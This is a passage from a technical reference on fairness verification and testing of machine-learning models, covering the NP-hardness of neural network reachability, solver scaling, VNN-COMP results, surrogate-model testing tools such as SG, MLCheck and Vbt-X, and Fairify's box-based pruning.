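If the attributes make every clause true, the sum is 0, so the model rejects $p=0$ and accepts $p=1$. If any clause is false, the sum is at least 1 and the model rejects both. So a discriminatory pair exists exactly when the formula has a solution. For the formula above, any applicant with $b=1$ gives such a pair.

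Tree ensembles are just as hard, by almost the same argument. Each neuron becomes a tree that tests the clause's variables one after another and outputs 0 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. One more tree outputs $\tfrac12$ for $p=1$ and $-\tfrac12$ for $p=0$. Each tree has at most four leaves and is trivial to check alone, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding up their outputs.

The original proof for networks had a gap, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired. Katz and colleagues let inputs take any real value from 0 to 1, so they needed extra neurons to exclude values in between. For a very small $\varepsilon$, these neurons compute

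$$\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon),$$

and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. But $x=0.5$ gives 0, which passes. This is a serious flaw, because setting every variable to 0.5 makes the literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and so makes every clause count as true. Every formula would then appear to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange use

$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$$

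instead, which equals 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. They add that Katz and colleagues fixed the problem in a different way in a later version. The fairness query above doesn't need this step, since its attributes are whole numbers to begin with.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an extended version of their paper, shows that the problem is also hard for networks that use only ReLU activations, and that it remains in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

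They also show where the difficulty lies. If someone supplies the activation pattern, what remains is a set of linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, trying every pattern therefore takes polynomial time, however many real-valued inputs they have. (Whole-number inputs can bring back the subset-sum problem.)

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so no one should expect a solver that is fast and exact on every network. A network trained on census data need not be as hard as a difficult 3-SAT formula, though, and some large networks are quick to verify.

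### Counting activation patterns

The simplest exact method is *case splitting*. The solver picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive, considers each possibility as a separate case, and splits each case again on the next neuron. With $n$ undecided neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases. A fairness query contains two copies of the network, so the limit is $2^{2n}$. For a network with 50 hidden neurons, that is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$ cases.

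Far fewer patterns can occur. In the small network from the previous section, set $p=0$ in one copy and $p'=1$ in the other. The four neurons could in principle form 16 patterns, but as $n$ rises from 0 to 10, only four appear (counting a sum of exactly 0 as inactive):

| $n$ | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | none |
| 4–5 | $h_1'$ |
| 6–8 | $h_1$, $h_1'$ |
| 9–10 | $h_1$, $h_1'$, $h_2$, $h_2'$ |

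The number is small for a geometric reason. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on where its weighted sum crosses 0. With one input, that is a point on a line. With two inputs it is a line in a plane, and with more it is a flat surface that cuts the input space in two. Here the neurons switch at 5, 3, 8 and 8, so three distinct points cut the line into four pieces.

For one hidden layer with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the number of pieces is at most

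$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

For 50 neurons and 13 inputs, this is about $5.3\times10^{11}$, roughly 2,000 times smaller than $2^{50}\approx1.1\times10^{15}$. A solver that settled a million pieces per second would still need about six days.

Adding the second copy undoes this reduction. If one of the 13 inputs is protected, then for each choice of $p$ and $p'$ the two copies place 100 cuts in the space of the 12 remaining inputs. The formula allows about $1.2\times10^{15}$ pieces, which would take the same solver 38 years. This somewhat overstates the number, because the two copies of a first-layer neuron have sums that differ only by a constant, which makes their cuts parallel. The copy with the larger sum is active whenever the other is, so each neuron has three joint states instead of four. That still leaves $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$, combinations of states. In deeper networks,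 the cuts of later layers bend wherever an earlier neuron switches, so the formula no longer applies.

Good solvers avoid visiting most of the cases. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, and splits on that neuron only after trying to repair the mismatch five times. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns. Reluplex made a total of about 1.5 million splits to prove one property on 41 of the networks. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often narrowed the ranges enough to determine whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive.

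General-purpose solvers did much worse. Katz and colleagues gave several of them eight simple queries on two of these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Z3, which Biswas and Rajan later used in Fairify, solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it couldn't avoid case splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

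### From one person to the whole domain

The number of undecided neurons depends on the region of inputs as well as on the network. If each input can move by at most $\delta$ from its value at a fixed point $x_0$, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron can change by at most $\delta\sum_j|w_j|$. If the sum at $x_0$ is further from 0 than that, the neuron keeps the same state, active or inactive, throughout the region. Most neurons are settled in this way before the solver starts when $\delta$ is small, but the number falls to a few as $\delta$ grows.

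The small network shows the same effect. For $n$ from 6 to 8, both copies of $h_1$ are always active and both copies of $h_2$ are always inactive, so a solver has one linear case to check. For $n$ from 0 to 10, all four neurons are undecided.

Katz and colleagues measured the cost of widening the region. They took one ACAS Xu network and a fixed input, and proved with Reluplex that no input within a distance $\delta$ gets different advice:

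| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

For the slowest of the five inputs tested, making the region ten times as wide made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. Proofs for the other inputs that could be proved robust at several widths also took longer as the region grew.

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a property they call global robustness, which requires that no two nearby inputs, anywhere in the domain, get very different outputs. Like a fairness query, the query for this property covers the whole domain and needs two copies of the network. They could prove the property only for small networks, which they attributed to both the doubled number of neurons and the size of the domain.

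The check for one given person is at the other extreme. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) formulates it as a MILP in which only the protected attributes can vary. The model's decision for this person is already known, so the query needs just one copy of the network, constrained to give the opposite decision. Only changes in the protected attributes can affect a neuron's input, so few neurons can switch between active and inactive. If race or sex is the only protected attribute, running the model a few times gives the same answer, so a solver is useful only when several protected attributes combine or when one of them is continuous.

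Mohammadi and colleagues use such checks while the model is in service. For each applicant, their tool returns the majority decision across all possible protected values. Everyone with the same unprotected attributes then gets the same answer, so the combined system is individually fair by construction, although the network inside it may not be. Certifying the network itself would require proving in advance that changing the protected values would not change the decision for any possible applicant.

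### Finding a pair and ruling one out

A solver can stop as soon as it finds one discriminatory pair, but to return UNSAT it has to exclude every case, one by one or in groups. The same holds when a tool divides the domain into smaller boxes. As Biswas and Rajan explain, one SAT box makes the whole query SAT, while the model can be certified only if every box is UNSAT. If any box times out, the tool cannot certify the model.

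For another of Katz and colleagues' five inputs, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an input with different advice at $\delta=0.05$. At $\delta=0.025$, it took 609 seconds to prove that there was none, even though the region was smaller.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, offers a cleaner comparison. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as in the hardness proof. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the benchmark's author knew in advance which ones. Four tools solved all 100. Three others matched them on the formulas with solutions, finding all 50, but NNV and n2v proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable, and ACT proved one.

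However, SAT isn't always the easier answer to reach. Another benchmark in the competition, SoundnessBench, contains violations that its designers hid from gradient-based search. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found 45 of them, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found seven. If violations are rare and nothing guides the solver towards them, it may have to search nearly as many cases as it would to prove that none exist.

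An UNSAT answer also requires more trust in the tool, since there is no quick way to check it. Bugs are a concern, and even α,β-CROWN gave one answer on SoundnessBench that the organisers penalised as incorrect. A long-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require solvers to produce proofs of their UNSAT answers that a separate program could check.

### Comparing more than two people

For yes-or-no decisions, two copies of the network are enough, however many groups there are. If five people who differ only in race don't all get the same decision, at least two of them get different decisions, and the query for pairs finds them.

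Measuring how widely the scores spread takes more copies of the network. Akash and colleagues call a model *k-discriminant* if people who share all their unprotected attributes fall into $k$ clearly different score groups. To check level $k$, they need up to $k+1$ copies of the network, all with the same unprotected attributes. AC2, one of the census networks, has 90 possible combinations of protected values, and their tool found people whose scores fell into as many as 19 groups. Checking that level exactly could take 20 copies, so a network with 50 hidden neurons would become a problem with 1,000 neurons. Akash and colleagues therefore use exact solving only to find pairs, then start a randomised search from those pairs to look for larger numbers of groups.

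### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best general verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. In 2017, Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, to prove one property on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it timed out on the other four. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 queries covering ten properties of these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools solved all 186, though on much better hardware.

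α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked it ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It computes ranges for all neurons at once on a graphics processor, and splits a problem into cases only where those ranges don't settle it. In the main track of 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Vibecheck, which a group at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

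The size of the networks in these results says little without the size of the input regions:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by one query | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | small changes to one image | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
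| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | the whole state space, 2–6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | a whole square, 2 inputs | 32 of 32 |

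The first five rows concern only local robustness. VGG-16's 138 million parameters are the largest number in the table, but each proof covers the neighbourhood of a single picture, and in some queries only one pixel can change.

The last two rows are closer to a fairness query because each query covers the whole input domain. But these networks have only two to six inputs, compared with 13 for the census data and 20 for German Credit. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the lattice networks have tens of millions of parameters, but most of these are zero, and with only two inputs even many neurons divide the domain into a manageable number of pieces.

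Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and apply a softmax in the middle of the network, so fixing which neurons are active no longer leaves a linear formula. To make verification feasible, the benchmark uses vision transformers with only two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaces one standard component with a simpler one. These networks are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN still proved local robustness in only 123 of 200 cases within the 100-second limit.

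ACT reported a proof in all 200 cases, but the benchmark can't confirm that those proofs are correct. Its designers had removed nearly all the cases with a known violation, so a tool that answered "proved" every time, even wrongly, would have got the same score. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

Results on text need similar care. In the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools verify only the small classifier that takes this list as input, so the proof does not cover the language model.

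No benchmark in the 2026 competition tests fairness. Until that year, the competition's query format couldn't express a property involving two runs of the same network, so a fairness query would have needed a merged network like the one Huang and colleagues build. The new format removes this limit, and two new benchmarks use it on ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, one tests monotonicity, which involves two runs of the same network, and the other compares different networks. Five tools entered the monotonicity benchmark, and four of them found violations in all 50 cases. These results show that the four tools can find a violating pair across two runs, but with no UNSAT cases, the benchmark doesn't test whether they can prove that none exists. In the other benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 cases and found violations in the remaining four, so proofs about two networks of this size are possible.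 The competition's report doesn't give the width of the input regions, which matters as much for a fairness certificate as the number of neurons.

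## Solving on a simpler stand-in for a black-box model

An outside auditor often can't see the weights or branches that an exact solver needs, and the model may be too large for a solver. From 2018 on, several research groups avoided both problems by training a small *stand-in model* to imitate the one under test. The solver works on the stand-in, and the auditor only has to run the real model on chosen inputs.

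### The loop of verification-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim designed verification-based testing to check monotonicity. Later the same year they applied it to fairness in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (2020). For fairness, the loop runs as follows:

1. Generate random inputs, run the model on them and record its decisions.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Encode two copies of the tree together with the negated fairness property, and call the solver.
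4. If the answer is UNSAT, stop without a result.
5. If it is SAT, collect more solutions of the same query and run the real model on all of them.
6. If the model gives the two members of any pair different decisions, report that pair. Otherwise, take the inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, add them to the records with the model's decisions, and return to step 2.

In their monotonicity experiments, Sharma and Wehrheim drew 90% of the initial inputs at random and took the other 10% from the training data. They stopped a run after about 1,000 candidate pairs.

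The small network from the section on constraints can serve as the black box. It accepts applicants with $p=0$ from $n=7$ upwards and applicants with $p=1$ from $n=5$ upwards, so its discriminatory pairs are at $n=5$ and $n=6$. Suppose the tester starts with six inputs:

| $n$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decision | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

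One tree that fits all six rejects everyone with $n<4$. Otherwise, it accepts everyone with $p=1$, but accepts applicants with $p=0$ only if $n>7.5$. This tree has discriminatory pairs at $n=4$, 5, 6 and 7. If the solver returns the pair at $n=4$, the tester runs the network on it and gets two rejections. The pair is a false alarm, because the tree wrongly accepted the applicant with $p=1$ and $n=4$. The tester adds that input to the records with the decision "no", and the new tree's first cut moves up to 4.5. If the solver now returns the pair at $n=5$ or $n=6$, the network gives the two applicants different decisions and the search ends. If it returns the pair at $n=7$, that is another false alarm, and the tester has to train the tree again.

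Every pair the loop reports is real, because the model itself made both decisions. The solver's part also takes little computation. Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate the typical size with a tree they trained on the Adult data, which had 4,673 nodes. A binary tree of that size has 2,337 leaves, so the solver has fewer than three million pairs of leaves to compare.

### Getting many different solutions

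Retraining takes time, so it makes sense to test a batch of candidates before training each new tree. But a solver returns one solution per call, and repeating the query may return the same one. Sharma and Wehrheim therefore use two methods, *data pruning* and *branch pruning*, to add constraints that exclude what the solver has already found.

Data pruning forbids a value from the last solution. In their loan tree, with contract length as the protected attribute, Z3 might return two applicants with an income of 30, one with a contract of 9 and the other with a contract of 10. If the tester adds the constraint that the first contract is not 9, Z3 might return 8, and then 7 if the tester forbids 8 as well. Each new pair still falls into the same two leaves of the tree.

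The printed algorithm forbids one value at a time, for each attribute of each person, so with 13 attributes it makes up to 26 further calls. In a fairness query, nearly half of these are redundant because the two people must have the same unprotected attributes. For example, forbidding an income of 30 for one already forbids it for the other.

Branch pruning negates a condition on the path that one of the two people takes through the tree. The applicant with the contract of 9 reaches a high loan through the conditions $\mathit{contract}<10$ and $\mathit{income}\ge30$. Negating the income condition restricts the solver to incomes below 30, where there is a different kind of violation, because a short contract gets no loan and a long one gets a medium loan. Negating the contract condition is less useful, because the solver can satisfy it by swapping the two applicants.

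For monotonicity, Sharma and Wehrheim measured the share of candidates that the real model confirmed. Branch pruning did better when the other attributes could differ between the two people, and data pruning did better when they had to be equal, as in a fairness query. In that second setting, the real model confirmed at most 25% of candidates, and the rest were false alarms.

### Results on 90 models

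Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on ten data sets and tested the resulting 90 models for monotonicity. They compared the loop with two methods that use no solver. *Adaptive random testing* spreads its random pairs as far apart as possible, and *property-based testing* generates random inputs that meet a stated condition. Each method could test about 1,000 pairs per model.

Verification-based testing found violations in 68 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. LightGBM, a learning algorithm, can enforce monotonicity during training, but two of its ten models still had a few violating pairs. Only verification-based testing, which uses a solver, found them. A solver should help most in cases like these, because random draws will rarely hit a few pairs in a large domain.

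At least one of the random methods also found a violation in nine models where verification-based testing found none. All nine were trained on either ERA or ESL, two data sets on which the models had low accuracy. Sharma and Wehrheim think the trees generalised from these data differently than the models did, and so imitated the models poorly.

The number of retrainings also indicates how well the trees imitate the models. About 30% of the models needed no retraining, and most of the others needed ten or fewer rounds. Models trained on the Adult data needed more, averaging 37 for logistic regression and 26 for naive Bayes. A logistic regression model separates the classes with one slanted boundary, which a tree has to approximate with many small steps, each along a single attribute. Such a model can therefore be hard to imitate with a tree, even though it is trivial to check when its weights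 are available.

### SG: path conditions from local explanations

Two years earlier, *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) combined a solver with many small stand-ins instead of one large one. Later papers call this method SG. It adapts *dynamic symbolic execution*, a way of testing ordinary programs. The tester runs the program on one input, records the conditions at each branch, negates one of them and solves for an input that takes the other branch.

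Their example program first checks whether $x+y>0$. If so, it sets $p=x-y$; otherwise, it sets $p=x+2y$. It then checks whether $p>0$. The input $(2,3)$ passes the first check and fails the second. Negating the second condition gives $x+y>0$ and $x-y>0$, and the solver returns $(3,2)$. Negating the first leads to $(-2,1)$, and one more step leads to $(-2,2)$. These four inputs cover all four paths through the program.

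A black-box model has no visible branches, so SG obtains substitutes using LIME, which explains a single decision by sampling nearby inputs and fitting a simple model to the results. Agarwal and colleagues use a decision tree as the simple model, and the input's path through this tree serves as the list of conditions. Each condition has a confidence score, which estimates how much the decision depends on it.

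Suppose that an applicant's path is "income below 40" with confidence 0.6, "savings below 5" with 0.4, and "more than two years at this address" with 0.1. SG can continue in two ways:

- *Undirected search* looks for new territory. It goes down the path, keeps the conditions so far, negates the next one and drops the rest. Here it would try an income of 40 or more, then an income below 40 with savings of 5 or more. It stops at the first condition with a confidence below 0.3.
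- *Directed search* starts once an applicant turns out to belong to a discriminatory pair. It negates a single condition with a confidence below 0.2 and keeps all the others. Here it would look for someone with the same low income and savings who has spent two years or less at the address. Since that condition hardly affects the decision, the new applicant will probably be as sensitive to the protected attribute as the old one.

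Neither search negates conditions on protected attributes. SG sorts the training data into four clusters and draws starting points from each cluster in turn.

The solver does much less here than in verification-based testing. SG's query describes one person and contains no fairness property. After the solver returns a person, SG runs the real model with every value of the protected attribute to see whether the decision changes. An UNSAT answer therefore means only that nobody meets that list of conditions, and it is not evidence that the model, or even the local tree, is fair.

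Agarwal and colleagues tested SG on logistic regression models for twelve combinations of data set and protected attribute, generating at most 1,000 people for each. On average, 30.3% of the people SG generated belonged to a discriminatory pair, compared with 6.4% for THEMIS, an earlier tool that samples at random. On the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute, SG found 462 such people and THEMIS found one, but on a fraud-detection data set SG found none and THEMIS found three.

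Of the 3,638 cases SG found, 3,575 came from directed search, 59 from the training data and four from undirected search. For German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, a single case in the training data led to 597 more, and all 598 may reflect one fault in the model. SG is therefore very good at finding more cases once it has one, but undirected search, the part that explores new paths, contributed almost nothing in this experiment.

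The same team published a further version in *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019), and researchers usually compare later tools with this version. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) described THEMIS, SG and AEQUITAS, a tool that samples at random and then searches around the cases it finds, as effective but slow and prone to producing duplicates. Agarwal and colleagues had also run into duplicates, and changed THEMIS's code to remove them before making their comparison.

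### MLCheck against SG and AEQUITAS

MLCheck, whose `Assume` and `Assert` statements appeared in the section on constraints, extends the loop of verification-based testing to other properties. It can also use a small neural network as the stand-in instead of a tree, by default one with two layers of ten neurons.

That choice fixes the size of the solver's problem. Two copies of the stand-in together have 40 ReLU neurons and at most $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) activation patterns, whether the model under test is a logistic regression or a network with a billion weights.

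Sharma and colleagues also round the stand-in's weights to three decimal places to keep the numbers in the formula short. The solver therefore works on a slightly different network from the one they trained. A weight of 0.0004 on a protected attribute becomes 0, which removes its effect. If an attribute enters the network unscaled, with values up to 50,000, a rounding error of 0.0005 in its weight can shift a neuron's sum by 25. Rounding can't produce a false report, because MLCheck confirms each pair on the real model, but it is another reason MLCheck can miss a pair.

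Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with SG and AEQUITAS on six classifiers and two data sets, Adult and Credit, and averaged the number of discriminatory pairs over 20 runs. For logistic regression on the Adult data, the averages were:

| Tool | Discriminatory pairs found |
|---|---|
| MLCheck | 102.30 |
| AEQUITAS | 90.80 |
| SG | 30.20 |

MLCheck found more than three times as many pairs as SG here, but only 13% more than AEQUITAS. According to the paper's text, MLCheck had the highest count everywhere except for the random forest on the Adult data, but the paper's tables show SG ahead in two cases, the decision tree on the Adult data and the random forest on the Credit data. SG's lead on the decision tree is surprising, because a decision tree should be the easiest model for another tree to imitate.

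The comparison suggests that solving on a stand-in could compete with the best black-box testers of 2021 and often beat them. It doesn't establish how many separate faults each tool found, because a tool can greatly raise its count by searching near pairs it has already found, as SG's breakdown shows.

### Spreading the solutions with random XOR constraints

Both kinds of pruning start from a solution the solver happened to return, so the batch may cover only a small part of the tree. *Efficient Fairness Testing Through Hash-Based Sampling* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2022) replaced them with a technique for drawing varied solutions from a logical formula. Its tool, Vbt-X, otherwise keeps the verification-based testing loop.

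The technique relies on *XOR constraints*. The XOR of several true-or-false variables is true if an odd number of them are true. A random XOR constraint cuts the set of solutions roughly in half, and $s$ of them divide it into about $2^s$ small cells. The solver has to find a solution in one randomly chosen cell, and new constraints for the next call send it to a different cell.

Ages and incomes aren't true-or-false variables, so Vbt-X applies the constraints to the tests inside the tree. In the loan tree, let $z_1$ be true if income is below 30 and $z_2$ if it is below 50. With contract length as the protected attribute, there are violations for incomes below 30, where both variables are true, and for incomes from 30 up to 50, where only $z_2$ is true. The constraint

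$$z_1\oplus z_2=1$$

leaves only the incomes from 30 up to 50, and $z_1\oplus z_2=0$ leaves only those below 30. If a coin toss decides between the two, both kinds of violation have the same chance of appearing, however many possible applicants each contains. Data pruning could spend dozens of calls on the first kind before it reached the second.

Long XOR constraints are hard for solvers, so Zhao and colleagues remove every variable they can. The two people in a pair have the same income, so one set of income variables is enough for both. "Below 30" and "30 or more" are opposites, so one variable is enough to represent both. They also remove the variables for protected attributes, because these would mostly distinguish a pair from the same pair with its members swapped. To choose $s$, the tool adds random constraints until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, up to a maximum of 20, and then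 uses half that number.

With these shortcuts, the solutions are more varied than before but not guaranteed to be evenly spread. The original sampling method makes its draws more even by keeping a solution only if it is the only one in its cell. Vbt-X skips this check, and Zhao and colleagues call their way of choosing $s$ ad hoc.

Zhao and colleagues compared Vbt-X with the original loop on 16 combinations of classifier, data set and protected attribute, with ten runs of ten minutes for each combination. The original loop used branch pruning, which Sharma and Wehrheim had by then found more efficient than data pruning for fairness. Vbt-X found 2.92 times as many discriminatory inputs on average and 11 times as many in the best case. It found more than the original in 14 of the 16 cases.

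Much of this gain came from speed. Vbt-X generated 1.64 times as many tests in the same ten minutes, with an increase in all 16 cases. The share of tests confirmed on the real model rose by a factor of 1.47 on average, but it improved in only 11 cases. The reductions in the number of variables also helped. Without them, the version that chose $s$ automatically was too slow to find anything in most cases. With $s$ fixed at 10, they roughly doubled the number of discriminatory inputs found.

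### Why UNSAT on the stand-in proves so little

Suppose that the tester of the small network had drawn a different set of inputs:

| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A tree can fit these perfectly with a single test that accepts everyone with $n>6$. The tree doesn't use $p$, so the solver returns UNSAT and the loop stops. The tree agrees with the network on 20 of the 22 possible inputs, or 91%. The two it gets wrong, $p=1$ with $n=5$ or $n=6$, are the ones that make the network discriminatory.

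Retraining doesn't help find discriminatory pairs that the tree misses, because the loop retrains only after a false alarm. A false alarm occurs when the tester runs the model on a pair that is discriminatory in the tree and finds no discrimination. The solver never proposes a pair that is discriminatory only in the model, so the tester never runs the model on it and no new record corrects the tree. In Sharma and Wehrheim's monotonicity experiments, the first tree had no violations for seven of the 90 models, and the published algorithm stopped there. A tester could instead draw more random inputs and train the tree again.

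An UNSAT answer still has some value if the tester knows how often the tree and the model disagree. Suppose the protected attribute has two values and the tree and the model disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. If the tree has no discriminatory pair, every discriminatory pair in the model must contain at least one input on which they disagree. The share of pairs that are discriminatory is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 2/22 and the share is 2/11, which equals this bound.

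This limits how common discriminatory pairs are, but can't rule them out unless $\varepsilon$ is zero. A tree that agreed with the credit network GC3 on 99.99% of its 435 trillion possible inputs would still disagree on more than 43 billion. The tester would also have to estimate $\varepsilon$ by running the model on random inputs, and could use those same runs to test random pairs directly.

The same difficulty arises whenever someone learns a model of a system whose internals they can't inspect. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025), which concerns network protocols and embedded controllers, notes that a tester can't be sure a learned model is correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states in the system. The equivalent for a decision model would be a guarantee that some tree of a known size reproduces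 it exactly, which an auditor of a black box has no way to obtain.

A stand-in makes solving more practical, but the solver can no longer certify the original model. Solving also gets harder as the tester requires a closer imitation, because a tree that closely follows a complicated model needs many more leaves, and a network needs more neurons.

### Later tools

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, who developed Vbt-X, later kept the decision tree but moved away from random XOR constraints. Their tool AFT, introduced in *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024), generates tests by sampling paths of the tree. They report that it was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, then a leading black-box tool based on genetic search, and that the cases it found were 1.16 times as diverse. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a fairness tool for programmers' editors, still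 lists AFT and SG among black-box test generators.

Counts of discriminatory cases may be misleading. According to a preliminary evaluation in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* (2024), many of the cases that leading tools find may not be valid data. Stand-ins are vulnerable to this problem because most of their training inputs are random combinations of attributes, and the solver can return any combination that the domain constraints allow.

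The case for a stand-in is weaker now for auditors who can inspect the model's internals. For tree ensembles, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extend Sharma and Wehrheim's encoding of a single tree to every tree in the real model, so an UNSAT answer is a certificate for the model itself. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* cites a framework that combines MILP and SMT to analyse how sensitive ensembles of up to 800 trees are to changes in their inputs. For neural networks, Huang and colleagues take path conditions from the network's own neurons, whereas SG had to take them from LIME's approximation.

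Stand-ins are still useful for models that an auditor can reach only through queries, including commercial language models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses one to audit GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on guessing people's professions from about 50,000 biographies. The audit estimates a group-fairness measure rather than looking for discriminatory pairs. The measure is the gap between groups in how well the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and the aim is to estimate it with as few queries as possible. The true gap was between about 0.02 and 0.045, and the paper counts how many queries each method needs to bring its average error below 0.05 or 0.02. An average error just under 0.05 would be larger than the gap itself, so only the stricter target is very useful for this model.

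## Exact solving on the network itself

An auditor who has a network's weights can encode the network itself for the solver. An UNSAT answer then proves that no inputs violate the fairness property being checked. The number of activation patterns makes this difficult. Biswas and Rajan's tool Fairify shrinks the network before calling the solver, while PyFair, from Huang and colleagues, keeps the whole network and explores its patterns one path at a time.

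### Boxes and inactive neurons

Biswas and Rajan noticed that in networks trained on short rows of personal data, many neurons stay inactive throughout any small part of the input domain. A neuron that always outputs 0 has no effect on the decision, so a tool can delete it without changing the answer. Fairify uses this in four steps:

1. Cut the range of each wide attribute into pieces, and form a box from every combination of pieces.
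2. For each box, make a copy of the network and delete the neurons that are inactive for every input in the box.
3. Give Z3 the fairness query for the box, with two copies of the reduced network and a time limit.
4. If time runs out, delete further neurons that only seem to be inactive, and try again.

To find inactive neurons, Fairify uses *interval arithmetic*, which computes the range of each neuron's weighted sum from the ranges of its inputs. If input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the sum is at most

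$$\sum_{w_j>0}w_ju_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_jl_j+b.$$

Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the minimum. If the maximum is 0 or less, Fairify deletes the neuron. If the minimum is above 0, the neuron is always active, so Fairify replaces it with its weighted sum.

In the small network from the section on constraints, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+2p-5)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(n-8)$ and $y=h_1-h_2-1$. Cutting $n$ into three pieces gives:

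| Box | Sum for $h_1$ | Sum for $h_2$ | Score in this box | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ from 0 to 3 | −5 to 0 | −8 to −5 | $y=-1$ | UNSAT |
| $n$ from 4 to 7 | −1 to 4 | −4 to −1 | $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+2p-5)-1$ | SAT |
| $n$ from 8 to 10 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 2 | $y=2+2p$ | UNSAT |

The ranges cover both values of $p$, so they hold for both copies of the network. In the first box, both copies of $h_1$ and both copies of $h_2$ are inactive, so everyone scores −1 and is rejected. This proves the box fair without running the solver. In the last box, neither sum is ever negative, so the network reduces to a linear formula that accepts everyone. Only the middle box needs a search, with one neuron per copy instead of two, and the solver finds the pair at $n=5$ or $n=6$.

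If a neuron's sum could fall on either side of 0, Fairify runs a second check, using Z3 to determine whether the neuron could be active given the ranges of the neurons in the previous layer. According to Biswas and Rajan, this finds inactive neurons that interval arithmetic missed. But the query they describe contains only those ranges, and when every input can vary freely within its range, the formula above already gives the exact maximum. The second check can therefore help only if it uses tighter ranges than the first.

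The boxes must not split the range of a protected attribute. Both people in a pair have to lie in the same box, so if age is protected and the boxes separate people in their twenties from people in their sixties, no query compares the two groups. Fairify's published algorithm doesn't split relaxed attributes, but it can split protected ones. This didn't matter in the main experiments, where the boxes were wide enough to hold every race, sex or age under test. In a later run on the bank network BM8, with age protected, the boxes were at most 10 wide. If the tool followed the algorithm as printed, its UNSAT answers in that run cover only pairs of similar age.

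The AC3 pair near the start of this reference comes from a box in which deletion removed 86.27% of the network. That figure fits 44 deletions among 51 neurons (50 hidden and one output). Six hidden neurons would then remain in each copy, lowering the limit on the number of activation patterns from $2^{100}$ to $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

### What Fairify settled

Biswas and Rajan first gave Z3 the full query for each of the 25 networks, without splitting the domain into boxes or deleting neurons. With 30 hours per network, Z3 solved the query for only one, AC6. Splitting the domain without deleting neurons gave the same result.

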